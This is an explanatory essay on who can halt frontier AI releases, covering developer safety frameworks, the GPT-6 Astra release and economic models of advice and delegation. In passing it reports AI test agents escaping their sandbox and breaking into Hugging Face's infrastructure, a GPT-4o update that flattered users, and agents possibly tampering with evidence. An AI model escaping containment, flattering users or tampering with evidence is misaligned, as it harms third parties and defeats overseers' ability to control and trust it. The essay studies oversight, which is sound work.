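# AI oversight by monitors who cannot halt deployment

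## What is authority to halt, and how does it differ from monitoring?

Before a company releases a large AI model, people check it for danger. Some work for the company. Others work for nonprofit evaluators, security firms or government institutes, and test the model by arrangement with its developer. A monitor is anyone whose task is to find and report danger in an AI system or in how a company develops it. Monitors run tests, read logs, attack the model's safeguards and write up what they find.

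Halting authority is the recognised power to delay, block, suspend or withdraw an AI system even when others want it to run. A monitor can hold this power. Some building inspectors, for example, can close a site. Few monitors of AI systems have it, and many are advisory bodies, so the decision-maker may lawfully reject their findings.

### One release, step by step

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published accounts of its decisions along the way, so the release is a convenient example. The rules came from the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches its Critical threshold.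 In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's staff did much of the testing of GPT-6 Astra. They ran automated tests of its hacking ability and had experts test it against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and built working attacks from them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports work by outside groups, including the security firm Irregular, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had limited time and did not complete its tests of how well monitors could follow Astra when it acts as an agent.

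Under the framework, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and describe the protections and remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads both reports, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group; in the framework's wording, the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse the leadership's decisions. Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay launches.

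Astra's path through this chain included several interruptions. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the break-in. Astra was not among the models involved, but OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company gave no release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI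 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model two days after the post, so outsiders who first learned of that judgement from the post had two days to object.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI both wrote the standard and found that it had met it. That finding may well have been right. Testers inside and outside the company supplied evidence and the Safety Advisory Group gave advice, but the power to stop lay with the leadership and, above it, the board. In *Path to Astra*, the company wrote "we" for each decision and named no person or committee. Other developers have similar arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies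 across the industry, found that providers keep discretion at key decision points and that most lack any mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions.

### The rights a monitor can hold

Some overseers have more authority than a tester who sends in a result but less than a board that can reverse a launch. The table lists the rights from weakest to strongest.

| Right | An example from AI |
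|---|---|
| To observe | Any OpenAI employee may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. |
| To report privately | Outside experts may give the Safety Advisory Group an opinion on the evidence, if the group asks for one. |
| To publish | The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Perez cites. |
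| To escalate | An OpenAI employee may raise a suspected breach of the framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. |
| To delay | The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board may hold up a launch. |
| To refuse sign-off | Astra models had to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations, tests of whether a model stays within its permitted limits, before OpenAI's staff could use them widely. |
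| To order withdrawal | In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models; unable to sort users by nationality, Anthropic withdrew both from everyone. |

An escalation right entitles a monitor to take an unresolved concern to someone with more power, such as a board or a regulator. OpenAI's procedure is a modest form of this right, since the company itself investigates the complaint. Under a sign-off rule, a release cannot go ahead until a named person or body approves it. A blocking test works in much the same way, except that the release needs a passing score instead of someone's approval.

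The biggest step is from the right to escalate to the right to delay. A monitor with only the first four rights can be correct and be heard by every decision-maker, and the release can still go ahead on schedule. When a monitor has the right to delay, or a stronger right, the objection itself changes what happens next. Proceeding despite a monitor's objection is an override, and decision-makers can override an adviser simply by deciding to proceed.

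In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes something close to an override in one of its own launches. In April 2025 it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of trial users liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the user data and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The update turned out to flatter users, endorse their doubts and fuel their anger, and OpenAI began to roll it back three days after completing the launch. At the time, only some of the company's safety tests could block a release, and its tests for deception and hallucination were mostly used to track progress. OpenAI has since committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

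An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to some internal systems and staff. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed such evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement the same day, as Perez notes. An embedded assessor may see far more than an ordinary outside tester but still have no power beyond a right to report.

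A monitor's formal powers also don't determine what will happen. According to Perez, the US government relied on voluntary agreements that gave it no power to order a delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but it asked for a delay and OpenAI complied under protest. The table ranks what each monitor is allowed to do, and a request from a government with other means of pressure can carry more weight than its rank suggests.

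### Four things to stop

"Stopping an AI system" can mean any of four things, and having the power to do one does not give someone the power to do the others.

The earliest stage at which a developer can halt a model is the training run. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held back some large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for longer than the initial two weeks. It restarted one on 28 August. Outsiders can rarely see such a run, let alone object to it.

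The next stage is internal use, by the developer's staff or in the developer's own tests, and this is when the break-in happened. A monitor with an absolute veto over public release could have done nothing about it, because no release was under way. A model's rating matters at this stage because, under OpenAI's framework, a High rating mainly restricts deployment, while a Critical rating also restricts development. The people who assign the rating therefore also decide how much of the company's work the rules cover.

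Most discussion concerns public release, and a company can hold back part of a release. OpenAI released Astra broadly but at first reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

Halting a system that is already running can mean pausing one task or withdrawing the whole model. Astra's live monitoring can pause a task that looks unauthorised, after which a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before it continues. Withdrawing a model is a bigger step. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night and on the Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had an earlier version to return to and controlled the servers. In a survey of laws and company policies, Perez found no frontier developer's framework that provides for halting a model already in operation.

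### Perez's four questions

Perez considers the phrase "kill switch" misleading because stopping something dangerous takes an institution as well as a device. His framework covers four aspects of any stop: technical affordances (what interruption is technically possible, where, how fast and with what side effects), interruption authority (who may interrupt, and against whose objection), epistemic triggers (what evidence is enough to justify interrupting), and epistemic standing (whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence).

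His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. All four questions are easy to answer: the button stops the machine at once, anyone present may press it, the hazard is in plain view, and recognising it takes no expertise. Yet Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and two pulled at him briefly before moving on. Nobody pressed the button until a transit employee did at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

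The opposite error is a false stop, a halt that turns out to have been unnecessary. An abrupt stop can throw escalator riders off their feet, and anyone can press the button as a prank. For this reason, Washington's transit authority for a time chose not to publicise its escalator buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Any scheme that makes stopping easier will produce more false stops.

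After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the escalator stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Bystanders had the authority to stop the escalator in both incidents. Two incidents prove little, but they suggest that authority can go unused when the people who hold it do not think of it as theirs. A safety committee could just as easily have this problem.

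The second and fourth questions are easy to confuse, but a rule that California adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery separates them. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the power to order one. Despite its seniority, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, like the employee.

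The dispute over the Commerce Department's June order concerned authority, evidence and standing. The technical means to halt existed, since Anthropic could cut off access. The government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Whether the order was a false stop is still debatable. The episode also involved restart conditions, which are what someone must show before a halted system may run again. Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter that screens requests, to block the demonstrated bypass, and had restored worldwide access by 1 July.

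AI agents make it even harder to determine who can halt a system and on what evidence. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the operator of the servers can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. The evidence comes largely from the firm that wants to proceed, and a capable agent may tamper with that evidence.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which is close to the distinction between halting and monitoring. It uses a definition of control from management research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and defines oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. In the paper's scheme, control is applied before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of policy and governance,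 and it is used to detect failures, repair them, or give people incentives to prevent future ones.

Some oversight aims at prevention. Manheim and Homewood give the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. When testers find a weakness, someone must still change the model, restrict it or hold it back, so Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventative oversight ultimately requires control. They also count pre-deployment audits and internal and external review as oversight, which means that under their scheme almost everyone who examined Astra before its release was overseeing it.

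Their distinction concerns control of the AI system, but authority to halt also involves the right to use that control. An engineer with access to the servers can shut a model down, yet may have no right to do so without instructions. A board may have that right without knowing which servers to turn off. An effective stop requires both the ability and the right, along with a way for the monitor's finding to reach the person who has the right.

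The scheme also implies that giving monitors power is not enough, because every kind of oversight depends on detection. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems in which a human approves each decision only to tick a box. A sign-off rule can decay into the same formality. They still see some value in oversight without control, because a review after the fact can keep a failure from recurring, alert other firms and give managers a reason to be careful.

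### The thesis and its two rivals

Suppose a monitor correctly identifies a serious danger in an AI system in time for someone to act, and a technical means of stopping the system exists. The thesis examined here is that the warning will still often leave the outcome unchanged unless the monitor, or someone bound to act on the monitor's finding, has halting authority. The thesis is limited to "often" because in the Astra case OpenAI paused training and internal work although its testers and advisers had no power to make it do so, which suggests that monitoring without halting authority can sometimes achieve something.

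A competing explanation for oversight failures is that nobody detected the danger. If that is usually the cause, monitors with a veto would have had no reason to use it, and the money should go into better tests. The Hugging Face break-in fits this explanation at least in part. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

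The other rival explanation is that there was no technical means of stopping. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. The owner has complete authority over the account, but that authority does not stop the sales. His coding of about 1,400 AI incidents suggests that legal authority is missing in some kinds of case and technical capacity in others.

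To choose between the explanations in a given case, we have to establish when somebody first knew of the danger, how long a stop remained possible, and who could have ordered it during that time. The answers can support more than one explanation, as they do for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could have stopped the update by keeping the old version in place. Testers had doubts before the launch, but the people with the power to withhold the update found the user data more persuasive. These facts favour the thesis. But no tester had explicitly flagged flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, so the first rival explanation is also plausible.

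## Why might a correct warning fail to stop a release?

A company's leaders can believe a warning and still conclude that the company is better off going ahead with the release.

### A release worth 100

Suppose a firm gains 100 by releasing a model on time, and assume for simplicity that this is also society's whole gain from the release. The model may have a dangerous flaw. If it does, the firm will bear 500 of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers for example, and other people will bear 4,500. Halting the release avoids the harm but gives up the gain.

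Halting is in the firm's own interest when it expects to bear more than 100 of harm, which happens when the chance of danger is above 100/500, or 20%. If the decision took harm to everyone into account, the threshold would be 100/5,000, or 2%.

Now a monitor finds evidence that raises the chance of danger from 1% to 10%, and the firm's leaders accept the new figure.

| Chance of danger | Harm the firm expects to bear | Harm everyone expects to bear | Best for the firm | Best for everyone |
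|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 50 | Release | Release |
| 10% | 50 | 500 | Release | Halt |
| 25% | 125 | 1,250 | Halt | Halt |

At an estimate of 10%, the release leaves society 400 worse off on average, even after counting the gain, but the firm still expects to gain 50. The leaders therefore release the model, as they would have without the warning. More accurate tests would have changed their minds only if the results had pushed the estimate above 20%.

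The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar result for firms deciding how widely to use AI that exposes them to security breaches. When part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders, the best level of AI use for society is at or below the level the firm chooses, even if the firm already uses less AI than it would if there were no breaches.

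The firm's threshold depends on how much of the harm it would pay for and how much it would lose by stopping. If courts made it pay 1,000 of the harm, it would halt above 10%. If instead a short pause costing only 10 could fix the flaw, the firm would pause above 2%, the threshold at which society would want it to halt altogether. The firm therefore needs much less evidence to pause cheaply than to cancel. So OpenAI's decision to pause some of GPT-6 Astra's training may not show that it would give up the model, since the two-week pause may have cost it little by comparison.

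A monitor can also make the opposite error and halt a release that should go ahead. A monitor who makes the decision, gets blamed for any harm and gets no credit for a successful release has a reason to halt whenever the chance of danger is above zero. At a 1% chance, halting avoids an expected harm of 50 but gives up a gain of 100, so society is 50 worse off. Even a monitor who got credit for a tenth of the gain would halt above 0.2%, which is a tenth of the right threshold.

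Such a monitor can still do better than the firm. For example, some of the firm's planned releases might carry a 10% chance of danger and the rest 1%. The firm would release everything if left alone, while the monitor would halt everything. Society is better off with the monitor if more than one in nine releases is riskier.

Firms can also be too restrictive. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the choice between publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone run it, and keeping access under the developer's control. A laboratory may restrict a model more than is best for society if it earns money from controlled access and ignores how outsiders could have used the model to defend themselves. This could also happen in the invented release. If outsiders gained 900 from it, society's total gain would be 1,000 and the right threshold would be 20%, the same as the firm's. If they gained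 more, the firm would halt too readily. The usual worry that firms release too readily assumes that outsiders have much more to lose than to gain.

### Advice from an expert who wants something different

Unlike the leaders in the example, real leaders may not take the monitor's 10% at face value, because they know that a monitor may want more caution than they do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an expert can tell a decision-maker when their interests differ. In its model, the expert ends up reporting only a range that contains the truth.

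Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, solves the "uniform-quadratic" case, a simple one that economists often use to illustrate the model. When this case is applied to a release, the leaders choose a delay between 0 (release on schedule) and 1 (the longest delay possible), and only the monitor knows how dangerous the AI model is. The leaders would choose a delay of x if they knew too, and as far as they can tell, every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The monitor would prefer x + b, where b is the difference in preferences. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual delay and the one it wanted. If b is 0.1, the monitor wants a delay of 0.5 when the leaders would want 0.4 if they knew the danger.

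The monitor can't credibly report an exact figure. If the leaders believed every figure, a monitor who found 0.4 would report 0.5 to get a longer delay. The leaders would expect this and discount the figure, so the monitor would exaggerate more. A vague report can still be credible because the monitor can't exaggerate it slightly.

For neither side to gain by changing its behaviour, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, so only two fit. The monitor reports "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The leaders respond with the midpoint of the range, a delay of 0.15 or 0.65. A monitor who finds exactly 0.3 wants a delay of 0.4, which is equally far from both of these delays, so the monitor gains nothing by misreporting.

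With the monitor's advice, the leaders' average loss is about 0.031. Without it, they would choose 0.5 every time and lose 0.083 on average, so the advice helps. But it works badly for the gravest dangers. If x is 0.95, the monitor can only report "high", just as it would if x were 0.35, and the leaders choose a delay of 0.65. That is much shorter than the leaders would have wanted had they known x, even though the monitor told the truth and they interpreted the report correctly.

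Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, asked whether a decision-maker in this position should stop asking for advice and hand the decision to the expert. In the uniform-quadratic case, the monitor would then always choose x + 0.1, a delay slightly too long for the leaders. Their loss would be 0.1 squared, or 0.010, about a third of the loss from advice. Dessein found that, in general, handing over the decision is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty.

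In the uniform-quadratic case, once b exceeds about 0.29, the leaders do better by choosing a delay of 0.5 and ignoring the monitor than by delegating. Advice becomes useless once b reaches 0.25. Between these two values, the leaders would not believe anything the monitor told them, but they should still let the monitor decide. Ottaviani also reports an older result by Bengt Holmström that the leaders do best if they delegate with a ceiling on the delay. When b is 0.1, letting the monitor choose any delay up to 0.9 reduces the leaders' loss to about 0.009.

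Dessein found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives it up, unless their interests and the delegate's conflict to an extreme degree. So the power to override the monitor may leave even the leaders who hold it worse off.

### What the model leaves out

The leaders bear all these losses. Suppose the monitor wants a longer delay because it counts the harm to outsiders, and that x + 0.1 is the best delay for society. Society then loses nothing if the monitor decides and about 0.041 if the monitor only advises. As b grows, society has more reason to let the monitor decide, but the leaders stop being willing to allow it when b reaches 0.29. A firm that is free to choose will therefore give halting power to monitors who largely agree with it.

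Bester's *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* treats authority as a right to make decisions that affect other people, and finds it most efficient to give control to whoever has the highest stake. In the invented release, outsiders would bear nine-tenths of the harm. But Bester adds that when some parties know more than others, the best allocation also depends on what they tell each other, and outsiders know little about an unreleased model.

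Dessein's result also depends on the leaders having many options. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied decisions with only two, such as whether to approve a loan. An expert can't exaggerate by degrees when the only possible recommendations are yes and no. They found that a decision-maker with no information of her own does equally well by taking advice or delegating if the advice can sway her, and does better by keeping the decision if it can't. If she has some information of her own, she does better by taking advice than by delegating. Leaders choosing only between release and halt therefore have no selfish reason to let a monitor decide. But many real decisions include other options, such as a partial release like Astra's.

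The model also assumes that the monitor can offer only words. *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching notes by Wolitzky (2024), contrasts this "cheap talk" with evidence that the sender can't fake. If a tester hands over a working attack, the leaders can try it themselves, whatever they think of the tester's motives, but a tester who says that an AI model seems wrong somehow has nothing comparable to show. A decision-maker may also learn more by consulting several experts with different biases, because each report is a check on the others.

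Wolitzky also notes that every game of this kind has an outcome in which communication fails completely. If leaders ignore all warnings, the monitor has no reason to make them informative, and leaders are right to ignore uninformative warnings. A company could get stuck there even if its leaders and monitors wanted nearly the same thing.

### Who really decides, and who bothers to look?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert already knows the truth, but a monitor has to look for flaws, and how hard it looks may depend on who will make the decision.

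*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A busy chief executive may approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes, because picking something else blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the chief executive keeps the formal authority.

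"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a superior and a subordinate who both investigate a set of possible projects. With probability E, the superior learns which project is best for her and chooses it, whatever the subordinate wants. Otherwise, she approves the subordinate's proposal if he has found one. His work therefore affects the choice only with probability 1 − E. He keeps working until the marginal burden of effort equals (1 − E) times his benefit from getting his way, so he investigates less when his superior is more likely to overrule him.

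As a rough illustration, suppose a monitor would find 80% of serious flaws if its superior never interfered, and the burden of its effort grows with the square of that effort. If the superior makes up her own mind half the time, the monitor finds only 40%. Giving the monitor formal authority raises the figure to 60%, if it values the superior's favourite option half as much as its own and the superior's effort stays the same. In the full model, handing over authority also leads the superior to investigate less, and she loses control over the choice.

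A monitor that cannot halt a release can therefore still have real authority. If OpenAI's leaders can't judge a hacking evaluation, they may follow the Safety Advisory Group. But they may also defer to a product team if they depend on its account of whether a model is ready. A superior defers to a better-informed subordinate only when their aims are fairly close. In the invented release, the leaders knew everything the monitor knew and released the model anyway, because the two sides had different thresholds.

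Aghion and Tirole point out that their result concerns initiative, and that in ordinary supervision, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, closer checking makes people behave better. Their argument therefore applies better to open-ended searches for unknown flaws than to running a fixed list of tests.

Authority may also make a monitor less diligent. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) model an adviser who starts with a different opinion from the decision-maker and can look for evidence that she can check. The adviser works hard to persuade her and to avoid the suspicion that he is hiding evidence if he finds none. Letting him make the decision removes both motives. Deimen and Szalay (2017) add that authority affects what an expert chooses to learn. An expert who will decide alone learns what serves their own interests, while one who must persuade someone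 else may have reason to gather information that is equally useful to both, and in those cases advice works better than delegation.

These findings only partly conflict with Aghion and Tirole's. A monitor who has to persuade will work hard if good evidence could change the decision. In the hypothetical release, that evidence would have to raise the estimated chance of danger above 20%. A monitor who expects to raise it to 10% at most has no reason to try to persuade anyone and will put in less effort, as Aghion and Tirole predict.

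### Warnings inside an organisation

Even when a warning is strong enough to change the leaders' decision, the organisation around them can weaken it or keep anyone from acting on it.

A tester's warning may pass through several managers before it reaches anyone who can stop a release, and each may tone it down to avoid looking alarmist or to protect a colleague's project. Suppose a tester puts the chance of danger at 30%, high enough for the firm in the example to halt in its own interest. If three managers each reduce the figure by a third, the leaders hear about 9% and release the model. This can happen without anyone lying, since a summary can leave out a worrying detail and still be accurate.

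People may also withhold information on purpose. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ greatly from his superior's shares less information with her, because she might use it to overrule him. A product team that knows of a flaw is in this position if reporting it could stop the release. A monitor who favours halting might also leave out reassuring results, like the adviser in Che and Kartik's model, who withholds some of what he finds when he disagrees with the decision-maker.

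A warning can also fail because the burden of proof has shifted from those who want to release the model to those who object. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI recalls asking whether to withhold it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The wording implies that release was the default and the testers had to justify stopping it. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the results of automated tests and user trials above the testers' judgement.

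A heavy burden of proof can make a firm act against its own interest. If the leaders in the hypothetical release require the monitor to show that danger is more likely than not, they will release despite a 40% chance of danger, even though the firm expects to bear 200 of harm for a gain of 100.

The leaders' default decision also affects whose advice they can believe. Garfagnini and colleagues analyse an adviser who leans towards accepting projects, but their reasoning applies in reverse to a monitor who leans towards halting. If the leaders would release without advice, the monitor can persuade them to halt only if the monitor leans slightly that way. If they would halt without advice, even a very cautious monitor's approval is persuasive, because the monitor was inclined to refuse. Putting the burden of proof on release therefore makes releases harder and a cautious monitor more useful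 to the leaders.

Deadlines make further testing more expensive. Suppose the leaders think there is a 10% chance of danger and could order a test that would show whether the danger is real. The test is worth 40 to the firm, because there is a 10% chance that it would prevent a release that would gain the firm 100 but cause it 500 in harm. Compared with releasing at once, the test is worth 490 to society, but the firm will skip it if waiting for the result would cost the firm 50. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

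People in a hurry also examine evidence less carefully. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, when they usually have to approve it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a more extreme case from war, in which officers had the authority to reject the output of AI targeting systems but approved it in as little as twenty seconds, which left them hardly any time to find a reason to reject it.

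A correct warning can fail when responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody has a personal reason to stop the release. Suppose ten executives share a release decision, and any one of them can halt it. Halting loses the firm 100, and the executive who halts takes all the blame for that loss. A harmful release loses the firm 500, but the ten share the blame, so each takes 50. An executive who cares only about blame will never halt, even if harm is certain. All ten already have the authority to halt, so giving it to more people would not help.

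Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that, across the industry, the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. They also observe that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Other people's earlier choices may therefore have settled most of the matter before a committee meets. They want a named person to own each important decision, so that a committee cannot obscure who is responsible.

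A named person needs real power over the release decision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including a way for the overseer to interrupt them. Perez objects that the requirement does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence, and argues that this approach to oversight pushes liability onto a frontline worker with no control over the system.

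Finally, warnings can become routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The term describes how people in an organisation come to accept a departure from their own standards because they have seen it before and nothing terrible followed. They adjust the standard to fit the departure, then judge the next departure against the new standard. Each step can seem reasonable to the people taking it, and nobody needs to break a rule knowingly.

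Some of this adjustment is legitimate, because an uneventful release is evidence of safety, though often weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a strange test result points to a real hazard, and that such a hazard would cause a disaster in one release out of ten. After five releases without a disaster, the chance that the hazard is real is still about 6%, so a team should not have stopped worrying by then.

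Exaggeration makes warnings easier to dismiss. Ottaviani considers an adviser who can't tell whether a decision-maker takes reports literally or corrects for exaggeration. If the two kinds of decision-maker are equally common and the adviser's preferences differ from theirs by 0.1, the adviser can always report 0.2 more than the truth. Literal-minded decision-makers overreact, while the others subtract 0.2 and learn the truth. If an honest monitor joined a firm where monitors usually exaggerated this way, experienced leaders would subtract 0.2 from an accurate report.

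The Hugging Face break-in may involve some normalisation. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers may have grown used to odd behaviour from agents under test. They may equally have failed to recognise something new, which would be poor detection rather than normalisation.

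### Would a veto change who gets the job?

A veto would keep leaders from ignoring a monitor's correct warning, but one objection is that it would also change who becomes the monitor. Suppose OpenAI gave the chair of its Safety Advisory Group a veto over releases. The company's leadership appoints the chair, and it would have a new reason to avoid anyone likely to use the veto. It might choose someone who is less independent or who sees fewer problems. In that case, adding the veto would mean replacing a perceptive monitor who has to persuade leaders with a weaker one who can block releases.

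Economic theory gives this objection some support. In the uniform-quadratic case, leaders who hand over a decision lose b squared, so they would prefer a monitor whose b is zero. In the invented release, that monitor would halt only above 20%, as the leaders would, so the veto would change nothing. But Che and Kartik find that leaders who keep the decision do best with an adviser who disagrees with them a little, because the disagreement makes the adviser work harder and reduces candour very little. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find cases in which someone delegating a decision prefers an amateur.

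How much this matters depends on how often leaders act on warnings. Suppose a perceptive adviser would find 80% of serious flaws, while someone the firm would trust with a veto would find 30% and halt the release each time. The adviser prevents more harm only if leaders act on more than three in eight of the adviser's warnings. In the invented release, leaders would not act on any warning that put the chance of danger between 2% and 20%, so even the weaker monitor would do more good in those cases. This assumes that the weaker monitor differs only in finding fewer flaws. A monitor who found every flaw but shared the firm's 20% threshold would not use the veto in those cases.

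A company that dislikes bad news can appoint a monitor who rarely brings any, even if the monitor only advises. The risk of such appointments is therefore a weaker argument for denying monitors a veto. However, a veto does give the leadership a stronger motive to choose such a monitor, and to replace one who has used the veto.

The objection is strongest when the people the veto would restrain also choose who holds it. A board or regulator making the appointment would not have the same reason to prefer a lenient monitor. It might prefer a strict one if the public would blame it for a disaster but give it no credit for a useful release. It could then appoint someone who halts at 1%.

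## What can a company's own safety team stop?

OpenAI expects its safety staff to pause a training run if they can't rule out that the model is breaking its limits. They can't hold back the finished model, because the company's leaders decide whether to release it and may reject the staff's advice. Senior people also make the release decision at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Who decides on a release

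METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including these three.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises on releases, but it settles some other questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how an AI model could cause severe harm. It can ask for deeper testing, and it decides whether the framework covers a particular model when staff can't tell. But OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk. Members serve for one year, after which the leadership may reappoint them, so a member who objects to several releases can stay on only if the people who wanted those releases agree. The leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after hearing the group's advice.

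Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, which looks like a sign-off rule, but the policy had no rule for disagreements between the two. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, is a co-founder, which gives him more influence than an ordinary employee and a larger financial interest in the company's success.

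Version 2 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, had a clearer sign-off rule. A model that had reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after a corporate governance body approved its safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable. Executives run the bodies DeepMind named as examples. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads its AGI Safety Council, and its chief operating officer co-chairs its Responsibility and Safety Council.

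| | OpenAI (version 2, 2025) | Anthropic (version 2.2, 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 2, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with comments from other teams | Staff, who prepare a safety case |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff and any outside experts consulted | No separate adviser named |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
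| Who may override | The board | No override described; the board learns of the decision before it takes effect | Nobody named |

Anthropic's framework has since reached version 3.4. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of DeepMind's framework, which the company updated in April 2026. Details in the Anthropic and DeepMind columns may therefore be out of date. OpenAI applied version 2 of its framework to GPT-6 Astra, but had announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

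None of these chains gives a veto over release to someone whose main job is testing. There is a case for this, since a tester who is blamed for bad releases but gets no credit for good ones will tend to halt too many, and a chief executive who decides alone can't blame a committee. But the executives who weigh the danger are also responsible for the company's revenue. Anthropic's officer and DeepMind's councils may be able to stop a release, but their threshold for doing so is probably close to that of the rest of the leadership.

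Recent laws have given some of these arrangements a legal basis without changing who decides. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of the decision chain for deployment. An executive who rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice is therefore using a power that the company's rules grant. The written justification may still make a careless override harder to defend later.

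### Pausing a training run

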